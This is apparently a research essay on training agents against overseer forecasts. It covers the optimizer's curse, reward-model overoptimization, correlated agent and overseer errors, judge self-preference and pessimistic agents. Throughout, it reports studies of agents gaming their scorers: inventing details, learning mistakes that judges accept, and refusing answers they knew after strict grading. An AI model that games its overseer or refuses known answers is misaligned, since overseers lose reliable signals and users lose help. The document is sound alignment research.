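Suppose an agent can take any of 100 steps, each with a true value of 0.50, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the highest forecast averages about 0.75. With ten steps it would average about 0.65, and with three about 0.585.

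Now suppose the true values also vary, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.141$$

and the top one is about 0.85. Only half of the variance in the forecasts comes from the true values, so only half of the top step's lead of 0.35 is real, and the step is worth about 0.68. That is much better than a random step but worse than the best of the 100, which is worth about 0.75 on average.

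The problem is smaller when there are few options and they differ a lot. In the invoicing repair, the overseer would succeed 70% of the time after reproducing the fault, 50% after patching and 30% after rewriting the module. The following figures come from results that Smith and Winkler (2007) published in a correction to their paper:

| Standard deviation of the forecast errors | Chance that the best step has the top forecast | Average overestimate for the top step |
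|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 92% | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.39 |

Errors that the forecasts share make the overestimate smaller, because they don't affect the ranking.

### Correcting a high forecast

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with what the overseer knew beforehand. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and forecast errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. Given a forecast $f$, the most probable true value is the $v$ that minimizes

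$$\frac{(v-m)^2}{\tau^2} + \frac{(f-v)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat v = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(f-m)$$

The correction pulls each forecast towards the mean, and noisier forecasts move further. With normal distributions, the corrected forecast is the average true value of steps that received the original forecast. In the example with 100 steps, the correction halves each forecast's distance from the mean, so the top forecast falls from 0.85 to 0.68.

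If every forecast is equally noisy, this correction doesn't change the order of the steps, so the agent makes the same choice. It can change the choice when some forecasts are noisier than others. With a prior mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.10:

| Step | Forecast | Noise | Factor | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Familiar | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.66 |

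titotal's blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates choices between charities with the same two factors. Half of the 30 charities had fairly reliable estimates and half had very noisy ones, but both groups were equally good on average. Picking the highest estimate led to a charity with a noisy estimate 93% of the time. After the correction, it led to one with a reliable estimate 90% of the time, and the chosen charity saved more lives on average.

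The correction requires estimates of both $\tau$ and $\sigma$, and developers rarely have good data on either. A developer who thought that true values varied by 0.30 instead of 0.10 would correct the two forecasts in the table to 0.71 and 0.69 and pick the unfamiliar step. The correction is even harder, as titotal points out, when several forecasts share errors or the distributions aren't normal.

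### How training selects for errors

An agent that chooses once among three steps has little opportunity to pick out errors. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection over thousands of updates, and a language model can vary its steps almost endlessly. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies an action's probability by an amount that grows with its score. If $e(a)$ is the error in the forecast for action $a$, and $\lambda$ measures how much training has taken place, the policy becomes

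$$\pi_\lambda(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{\lambda f(a)} = \pi_0(a)\,e^{\lambda v(a)}\,e^{\lambda e(a)}$$

An overestimate of 0.10 therefore makes an action more common as quickly as a true advantage of 0.10. If values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the average true value rises by $\lambda\tau^2$ while the average forecast rises by $\lambda(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, so the real share of the apparent gain is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, the same factor as in the correction. Only fixed errors count here, because they raise an action's score at every update, while noise that varies from one update to the next largely cancels out.

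Under this model, training always improves the true value, but by less than the forecasts suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) got a worse result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from preferences to score whole replies. These scores play the same role as a foresight model's scores for single steps. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones were trained to imitate it. As a language model was trained on a smaller model's scores, the score the large model gave its replies first rose and then fell.

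The same happened when the researchers skipped training and picked the reply with the highest score from a growing number of candidates. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from the original one. The true gain from picking replies closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues recognized that independent normal noise could not explain the fall. They mainly blamed replies unlike any that the small model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its data, for example, it might keep rewarding length long after extra length had stopped helping.

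### When selection brings no true gain

A few very large errors can also undo the benefit of selection. Suppose true values have a mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.10, and the forecasts are exact except that one step in 1,000 gets a forecast of 1.00 whatever it is worth. The agent picks at random from the steps with the highest forecasts:

| Steps the agent picks from | Average forecast | Average true value |
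|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Top 1% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Top 0.2% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Picking only from the top 0.1% is no better than picking at random, because nearly all of those steps rank that high by mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar rise and fall in a task with five possible outputs, where the scorer overrates two rare, poor ones. As selection gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

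Errors are heavy-tailed if their extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are independent of the true values and have a much heavier tail than the true values do, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no true gain. If the errors are independent with sufficiently light tails, and true values have no upper limit, the true gain grows without limit.

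Neither result applies literally to forecasts of the chance of success, which can't exceed 1. But the table shows that a limit on forecasts isn't enough protection when true values have the same limit.

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the agent close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. If the scorer overrates an action by 1,000, taking it once in 1,000 times adds about 1 to the average reward. If the error is ten times as large, taking the action a tenth as often adds the same amount. As the errors grow, the KL divergence needed for this gain shrinks towards zero.

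They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. That makes the most extreme failures seem less likely, but the proof of a true gain also requires errors to be independent of true values. In one of their counterexamples, the scorer judges very good and very bad options perfectly but makes large random errors about ordinary ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary options. An overseer who recognizes excellent steps but makes large random errors about ordinary ones would have the same problem.

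### Measurements from 2026

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of an agent's gain comes from the scorer's errors. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on scores from small reward models, and took the average score of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality. In one run, this share rose from 7% after 50 updates to 39% after 600. Quality levelled off but did not fall much, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

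The agents learned whatever their scorer overpaid for. Neither reward model could check facts, but the Qwen one favoured confident details and the Llama one favoured signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up:

| Agent and scorer | Factual questions left unanswered, before and after | Invented details about nonexistent things, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen agent, Qwen scorer | 10% → 10% | 83% → 97% |
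| Llama agent, Qwen scorer | 21% → 10% | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen agent, Llama scorer | 10% → 67% | 83% → 17% |
| Llama agent, Llama scorer | 21% → 98% | 95% → 30% |

The agents often invented details even before training, so the increase under the Qwen scorer is modest. The large rise in unanswered questions under the Llama scorer is more striking. Neither scorer did much to reward or penalize agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and the agents did so about as often after training as before. Training therefore seems to strengthen a bad habit when the scorer rewards it, and to leave it mostly unchanged when the scorer gives it little reward or penalty.

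Training also exposed errors that simple selection missed. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen models as both agent and scorer, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain after training. It accounted for none of the unmatched gain when they instead picked the best of up to 256 replies from the untrained agent. This is another reason to test a foresight model on the trained agent's steps as well.

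Better scorers help, but slowly. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the problem was most visible when the scorer agreed with the measure of true quality on only 73.6% of pairs, compared with 85.7% and 95.2% for two other scorers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on how much selection can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$. If true values are normally distributed with spread $\tau$, and a fraction $p$ of the possible replies is relevant to a given request, the true gain is at most

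$$\tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p=1$ and $K$ unlimited, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit only from $3.9\,\tau$ to $5.4\,\tau$. In the experiments, the best true gain followed the same slow curve from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but these experiments involved selecting or reweighting existing replies, not training the agent further.

### A second forecast for the chosen action

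A second overseer whose errors are independent of the first's can give an unbiased forecast for a step that the first one picked. In the example with 100 steps, the first overseer rates the chosen step 0.85, while a second, equally noisy overseer rates it at its true value of 0.68 on average. This corrects the forecast but doesn't improve the choice. Averaging both overseers' forecasts before choosing would lead to a slightly better step, with a true value of 0.70.

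Ordinary Q-learning always uses the highest estimate for the next situation, so its estimates can become inflated even if they start out right on average, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows. Double Q-learning picks the next action with one set of estimates and values it with another. According to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), this leads to slight underestimates under suitable assumptions. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) uses the lowest of several estimates, because averaging a limited number of them never completely removes the bias.

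A MONA overseer may overrate a step, as ordinary Q-learning can, by judging it on the best-looking next step. If three next steps are all worth 0.50 and the overseer's forecasts of their value have noise of 0.10, the overseer will credit the present step with about 0.585 on average. Asking someone else to value the chosen next step would bring the average back to 0.50.

Switching the reward to another overseer's forecasts helps only for a while, because the agent will start to learn that overseer's errors too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating a reward model during training corrected its scores, but the agent began exploiting each new version within 200 updates. A reward model that had also learned from an expert's written feedback held up better than one that had learned only from scores.

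A developer can instead keep some careful forecasts out of training and use them as a check. If the training forecasts keep rising while the separate ones stay flat, the agent is probably learning to exploit errors in the training forecasts, and the developer should stop training. This check works only if the overseers who make the two sets of forecasts make different mistakes.

Careful forecasts can also replace a random sample of the training scores, as a form of audit. Wang and colleagues tested audits that replaced the usual score with the reply's true quality, minus a penalty if the usual score was much too high. Auditing 20% of replies with a small penalty worked better than auditing 2% with a penalty ten times as large. Random audits worked as well as audits of suspicious replies, and slight evidence suggested that agents learned to stay just below the threshold for suspicion. In MONA,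 these audits would have to use careful forecasts instead of outcomes.

### Limits on selection

A developer can also stop the agent from always taking the top-rated action. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as what a person would probably do, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is also at most $1/q$ times as large, or 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

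In the table of selected steps, choosing from the top 1% gives the highest true value, 0.74. One in ten of the selected steps is overrated, compared with one in 1,000 before selection. The share can't rise above one in ten however large the errors are, because a quantilizer uses only the order of the forecasts. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect in their experiments as stopping training early. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the influence of a scorer's errors grows exponentially as developers weaken the penalty.

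The guarantee is weaker for long tasks. If each of ten steps can become ten times as likely, a given ten-step sequence can become ten billion times as likely. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the trusted distribution. Quantilizers also limit how often the agent takes good steps that are rare in that distribution. If the untrained agent reproduces the fault in only one of 1,000 repairs, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will do so at most 10% of the time, even with perfect forecasts.

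## When the agent and the overseer share the same blind spots

A language model agent passes over steps it rates lower before proposing one, so the overseer mostly sees steps the agent rates highly, including those it overrates. An overseer whose errors are unrelated to the agent's can catch these mistakes, but developers often build both from the same base model. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, used one copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash to score another copy's tests.

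Suppose the wrong invoice totals come from a currency conversion, but the base model strongly associates wrong totals with rounding. The agent will tend to rewrite the rounding code, and the overseer will probably rate that as a promising place to start.

### How a shared error gets past the overseer

Let $e_A$ and $e_O$ be the agent's and the overseer's errors about a step, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_O$ and a correlation of $\rho$. If the errors are normally distributed, the overseer's average error for a given error by the agent is

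$$\mathbb{E}[e_O \mid e_A] = \rho\,\sigma_O\,\frac{e_A}{\sigma_A}$$

Now let the agent choose among ten equally good steps by its own noisy estimates. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so with overseer noise of 0.10, the overseer overrates the chosen step by an average of

$$\rho \times 0.10 \times 1.54$$

The overseer's approval is unbiased if its errors are independent of the agent's. The bias is about 0.09 when the errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 0.15 when the correlation is 1, the same as if the overseer had picked its own favourite.

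This overestimate affects training because it raises the score of the step the agent already prefers relative to the alternatives. An equal overestimate for every step would cancel out. Suppose the agent occasionally tries another step that is actually 0.05 better, and neither model tends to misjudge it. An independent overseer scores that step 0.05 higher than the preferred one on average, so training moves the agent towards it. The related overseer scores the preferred step about 0.04 higher, so training reinforces the mistake.

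Asking the same overseer again doesn't help. With a correlation of 0.6, the overseer's error has a part that follows the agent's error, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and an unrelated part, with a standard deviation of 0.08. At best, the unrelated part is independent in each rating, and averaging 25 ratings shrinks it to 0.016. The total noise then falls from 0.10 to 0.062, but the overestimate for the agent's favourite is still 0.09. The average is more consistent than a single rating, but the correlation between its errors and the agent's rises to 0.97.

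### How much the errors of different models overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was 2 to 8 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies and architectures.

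Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of the models' confidence, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would agree if each drew its answers from its own stated probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, if two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.60 on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.60^2 + 0.40^2/3 = 0.41$. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.65, CAPA is 0.40.

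Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because the more similar models were more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Among 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with capability.

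The overlap is also large among recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each agreed with the reference labels 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the standard formula, three such judges are worth

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

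independent ones.

All these tests have an answer key or reference labels, but an overseer forecasting long-term value has neither. Two studies of real forecasts come closer to the overseer's situation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure is hard to interpret, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a 70% chance to an event that then didn't happen would have identical errors. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 0.07 to 0.14 on average.

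*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. On 113 questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4's differed more. Neither study had models estimate the value of an agent's step, so the correlation that matters most for a foresight reward is still unknown.

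### Judges that favour their own family

Models also tend to rate writing by similar models more highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every language model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about as much. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names offers little protection.

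*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models favour responses from their own model family. A judge may rate those responses highly because they are good, so the study compared how judges from four families rated the same responses, with no judge rating its own. Responses got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. Familiarity seems to explain much of this gap. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, per word fragment, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%.

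A bonus for the most typical steps would do harm, though an equal bonus for everything in a familiar style would not. For example, if the base model usually patches code immediately, a related overseer may favor patching over reproducing the fault because patching is more familiar. The agent would then get extra reward for its existing habit.

The layout of the prompt also affects how well a model judges its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and then rate them. When the models saw their patches in a new conversation, they almost always rated working patches above faulty ones (a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance). The score fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. Just telling the model that it had written the patch had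 little effect. If the overseer is a frozen copy of the agent, it should therefore judge each step in a new conversation.

### What training does with a shared error

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used one small model, Qwen3-4B, as both agent and judge. The model answered school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on those judgements. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The agent had learned to make mistakes that many language models accept. Judges from other model families also approved more of the wrong answers after training, and even a panel of three families that had to be unanimous passed 55% of them, up from 44%.

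Other results suggest that a judge's quality can matter more than its family. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small Qwen model against judges of similar size from three families. The study measured how much training increased each judge's acceptance of wrong answers, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The Qwen judge did best at 0.37, compared with 0.67 for a Llama judge and 0.85 for an OLMo judge. It was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. With only one judge per family at this size, the experiment can't separate the effects of family and skill, but it shows that an unrelated judge can be much easier to fool than one from the agent's own family.

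A shared error about a whole category may be worse than many errors about single answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict judge rejected eleven of the agent's twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Afterwards, the agent refused to name 98% of the other capitals of former states that it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused answers right, so it hadn't forgotten most of them.

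The researchers also took a more lenient grader and changed only those twelve verdicts by hand. Refusals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all twelve answers to 90% when it rejected them all. An overseer that underrates preparation could plausibly have a similar effect on an agent's work with new programs.

### Arguments for and against a related overseer

The simplest argument for a related overseer is cost, since a developer who already has the base model can run a frozen copy instead of buying or training another model. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes such a setup for comparison, in which a frozen Qwen3.5-9B judges the answers of the copy being trained.

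A related overseer may also interpret the agent's plans better. It shares the agent's knowledge of tools and probably breaks tasks down in a similar way, so it may recognize the value of a rewrite that another model would reject, and may predict the agent's next steps more accurately. The argument is reasonable, but none of these experiments tests it on forecasts of an agent's steps.

Yue and Vance provide some indirect support. They sampled an agent's answers before training it, then rewarded it for giving the answer that most of the samples agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. On new questions this worked about as well as training on the answer key. So a model's own uncertainty can be a good training signal even if no one checks its answers. But the method can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

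Direct comparisons favour an overseer from a different model family than the agent. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 models checked their own and one another's answers on nine sets of questions with known answers. The researchers calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. The gain was largest with checkers from other families and smallest when models checked themselves. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

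Strong reasoning models gained especially little from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because these models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models reconsidered their work in 96% of their answers. By the time such an agent proposes a step, it may have removed most of the mistakes a copy of it would notice.

In the earlier formula, the overestimate depends on the correlation multiplied by the noise, so a less accurate overseer can be worth having if it is independent enough. An overseer with noise of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.2 would overrate the agent's favourite by 0.06, less than the related overseer's 0.09. With a correlation of 0.4, the overestimate would be 0.12. The noisier overseer would also make more errors of its own, which the agent could learn to exploit during training.

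### Choosing overseers that differ

A developer can't rely on company names to find independent overseers. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. The table compares several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses:

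| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel has the most independent information, but a simple vote gives its weak members too much influence. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel won by 71.3% to 68.0%. Independent judges therefore seem most useful on questions that are hard for the best judges, which probably include many forecasts.

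Aitchison and colleagues found a similar benefit for real forecasts. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other members could replace them. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone. The differences are small and have no margins of error, so their ranking is more reliable than their sizes.

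Yue and Vance also tried replacing their judge with a majority vote of five models. Most of the five shared the judge's doubt, and the two agents still refused 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had known. So a developer should test candidate overseers on steps for which it has trusted forecasts, and check whether they make the same errors as the agent, especially errors that affect a whole type of step.

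### Checking where overseers disagree, and where they agree

Human checks cost a lot, so it makes sense to aim them at steps on which overseers disagree. How much this helps depends on the correlation of the errors. Suppose two overseers each choose the worse of two steps 20% of the time, and people settle every disagreement correctly:

| Correlation of errors | Choices people must check | Errors left afterwards |
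|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.56 | 14% | 13% |

When two overseers' errors are correlated, people have fewer disagreements to check, but most of the mistakes remain in the cases where the overseers agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones. On one language task, the nine judges' unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

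Even very different kinds of judge can share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with JEV and another model built to output decisions instead of text. The two kinds made many of the same errors, so passing cases from one to the other improved accuracy very little.

Humans should therefore check a random sample of the steps on which the overseers agree. In the example with a correlation of 0.56, about 15% of the agreed choices are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about 15 shared mistakes. The human checkers may share the models' misconceptions, since the models learned from human writing, so the checkers need evidence beyond their first impression.

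### Giving the overseer different information

Two copies of a model can reach different conclusions if they see different evidence. A survey of AI forecasting, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that giving each forecaster its own part of the evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving everyone the same evidence. In the invoicing repair, one overseer could read the code while another looks for patterns in the incorrect invoices. Each would know less than an overseer who saw everything, so the developer needs a good way to combine their forecasts.

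It can also help to hide the agent's proposal at first. Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before using the agent's, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. Telling the judge to work out the problem again had not helped. Before seeing the agent's choice, an overseer of an agent's steps could write down which step it would take and how useful the main alternatives seem.

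This remedy worked so well partly because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the agent had got wrong. The two were the same model, but the agent's answer format had suppressed its reasoning. A foresight overseer may have no such advantage over its agent. If the overseer would also have blamed the rounding code, committing to that view first won't help, but a list showing that only foreign-currency invoices have wrong totals could.

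## Scoring actions the overseer does not understand

Top Go players at first thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a blunder. If one of them had been the overseer scoring moves during AlphaGo's training, they might have forecast a 0.35 chance of winning after Move 37 and 0.52 after a more conventional move. Training on those scores would have made AlphaGo less likely to play moves like Move 37. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training used the results of finished games.

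Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to learn such moves, because outside Go an overseer may be unable to tell a brilliant step from one that exploits a flaw in the reward. In a blog post, they compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. They want training to give the agent no reason to leave that area. But an agent that tries things at random will still sometimes take a step outside it, and the overseer then has to score that step.

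### One case under three scoring rules

In the invoicing repair, suppose the overseer thinks a familiar step has a 0.60 ± 0.05 chance of leading to a repair, and an unfamiliar step 0.70 ± 0.30. The number after each ± is a standard deviation that measures how unsure the overseer is about the true chance. For example, the overseer might think the unfamiliar step is equally likely to be a shortcut with a 1.00 chance of leading to a repair or a mistake with a 0.40 chance.

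| Scoring rule | Familiar step | Unfamiliar step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.65 | 1.00 |

An overseer who subtracts $k$ standard deviations prefers the unfamiliar step only if $k$ is below 0.4.

If the overseer's estimates are right on average, scoring by the mean leads to the most repairs. High forecasts that are very uncertain tend to be too high, but pulling them towards a typical value corrects for that. A further penalty for uncertainty makes sense if a bad step could do harm that the forecast leaves out. Suppose the overseer knows that the mistake would also corrupt the customer's records, and counts this as a loss of 1. Including that loss in the forecast makes the mistake worth −0.60 and lowers the unfamiliar step's mean to 0.20, so the overseer prefers the familiar step without any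 penalty. The penalty is a crude way to account for harms that the overseer suspects but can't list.

The choice of rule also affects what the overseer can learn later. Suppose the agent takes the familiar step 90% of the time and the unfamiliar one 10% of the time. If the overseer scores steps by the mean, the unfamiliar step scores 0.09 above the agent's average, so the agent eventually takes it every time. If the step's true value is 0.40, the agent then succeeds in only 40% of repairs. MONA's training never corrects this, because outcomes don't change the score.

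If the overseer subtracts a standard deviation, the unfamiliar step scores 0.135 below the average and the agent gradually stops taking it. If the step is really worth 1.00, the agent gives up 40 successful repairs in every 100. Pessimism can keep a good step out of use indefinitely, because the overseer also stops seeing examples of the step and so has little chance to understand it and raise its score.

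Adding a standard deviation to the score would reward actions the overseer is unsure about, but it could also train the agent to do whatever confuses the overseer most. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bonus for uncertainty makes the agent explore, and it fades as the agent gains experience. A MONA overseer doesn't learn from what happens after each step, so its uncertainty and the bonus may never fade.

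Lowering scores for uncertainty can also improve the way an agent works. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post suggests that raters should prefer several steps that each make sense to a single leap they can't follow, even if it is correct. An agent trained this way might divide a rewrite into small edits that the overseer can judge confidently. But it might also learn to make a strange step look ordinary, for instance by describing a rewrite as a minor patch.

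### A theory of pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealized agent that always plans for the worst plausible case. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and assigns each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than $\beta$, such as 0.95. From this set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case return:

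$$\pi^\beta = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action for it. It is more likely to defer when it estimates that the mentor could earn much more than its own worst-case return, and it always defers when that return is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event $E$ that has not happened before. Their proof uses a world-model that matches reality until $E$ happens and then gives no reward ever again. Past experience can't rule this model out. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the set, so any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case return of zero. The probability that the agent never causes $E$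 first is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true model, and $c_E$ is the probability of the model with no reward after $E$, as a fraction of $w(\mu)$. If both numbers are 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.999995. Letting the agent watch the mentor for a long time first can raise $w(\mu)$ and make the requirement less extreme.

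This guarantee is attractive because it covers catastrophes that nobody thought to describe, as long as a program could recognize them within set limits on time and memory. But it also limits discovery, because under similar conditions a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take. If the mentor is a Go player who would never play Move 37, the agent probably won't play it either. The agent can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor would take. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

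The theory is far from a practical method. Nobody could compute this agent's choices except with a very simple set of world-models, and the performance results don't establish how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect even fairly pessimistic agents to do modestly better than a human mentor, but their argument is informal. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

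Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can even encourage reward hacking. They trained three versions of a language model on preferences, each with a stronger penalty than the last for departing from the model's original behaviour. They then trained each version further on scores from three small reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the earlier penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. This is weak evidence, since three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. They suggest that caution narrowed the range of the model's answers, but their measure of this range was almost the same for all three versions before the further training. Staying close to old behaviour is also a different kind of caution from giving uncertain steps lower scores.

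### How well uncertainty estimates flag unfamiliar steps

A penalty for uncertainty works only if the overseer knows when it cannot judge an action. The Go players thought Move 37 was a mistake, not that they were unable to judge it. If one of them had scored it 0.35 ± 0.05 and the conventional move 0.52 ± 0.05, every rule in the table would have ranked the conventional move higher.

For a trained reward model, developers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several versions of the model, use the average score as the forecast $r$, and use the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty $u$. A Bayesian reward model instead calculates how uncertain its training data leave it. In a simple version,

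$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

where $z$ is a list of numbers representing the step and $H$ summarizes the training examples. The uncertainty is large when $z$ differs from the average in ways that the training examples rarely did. Either method gives a cautious score of $r-ku$.

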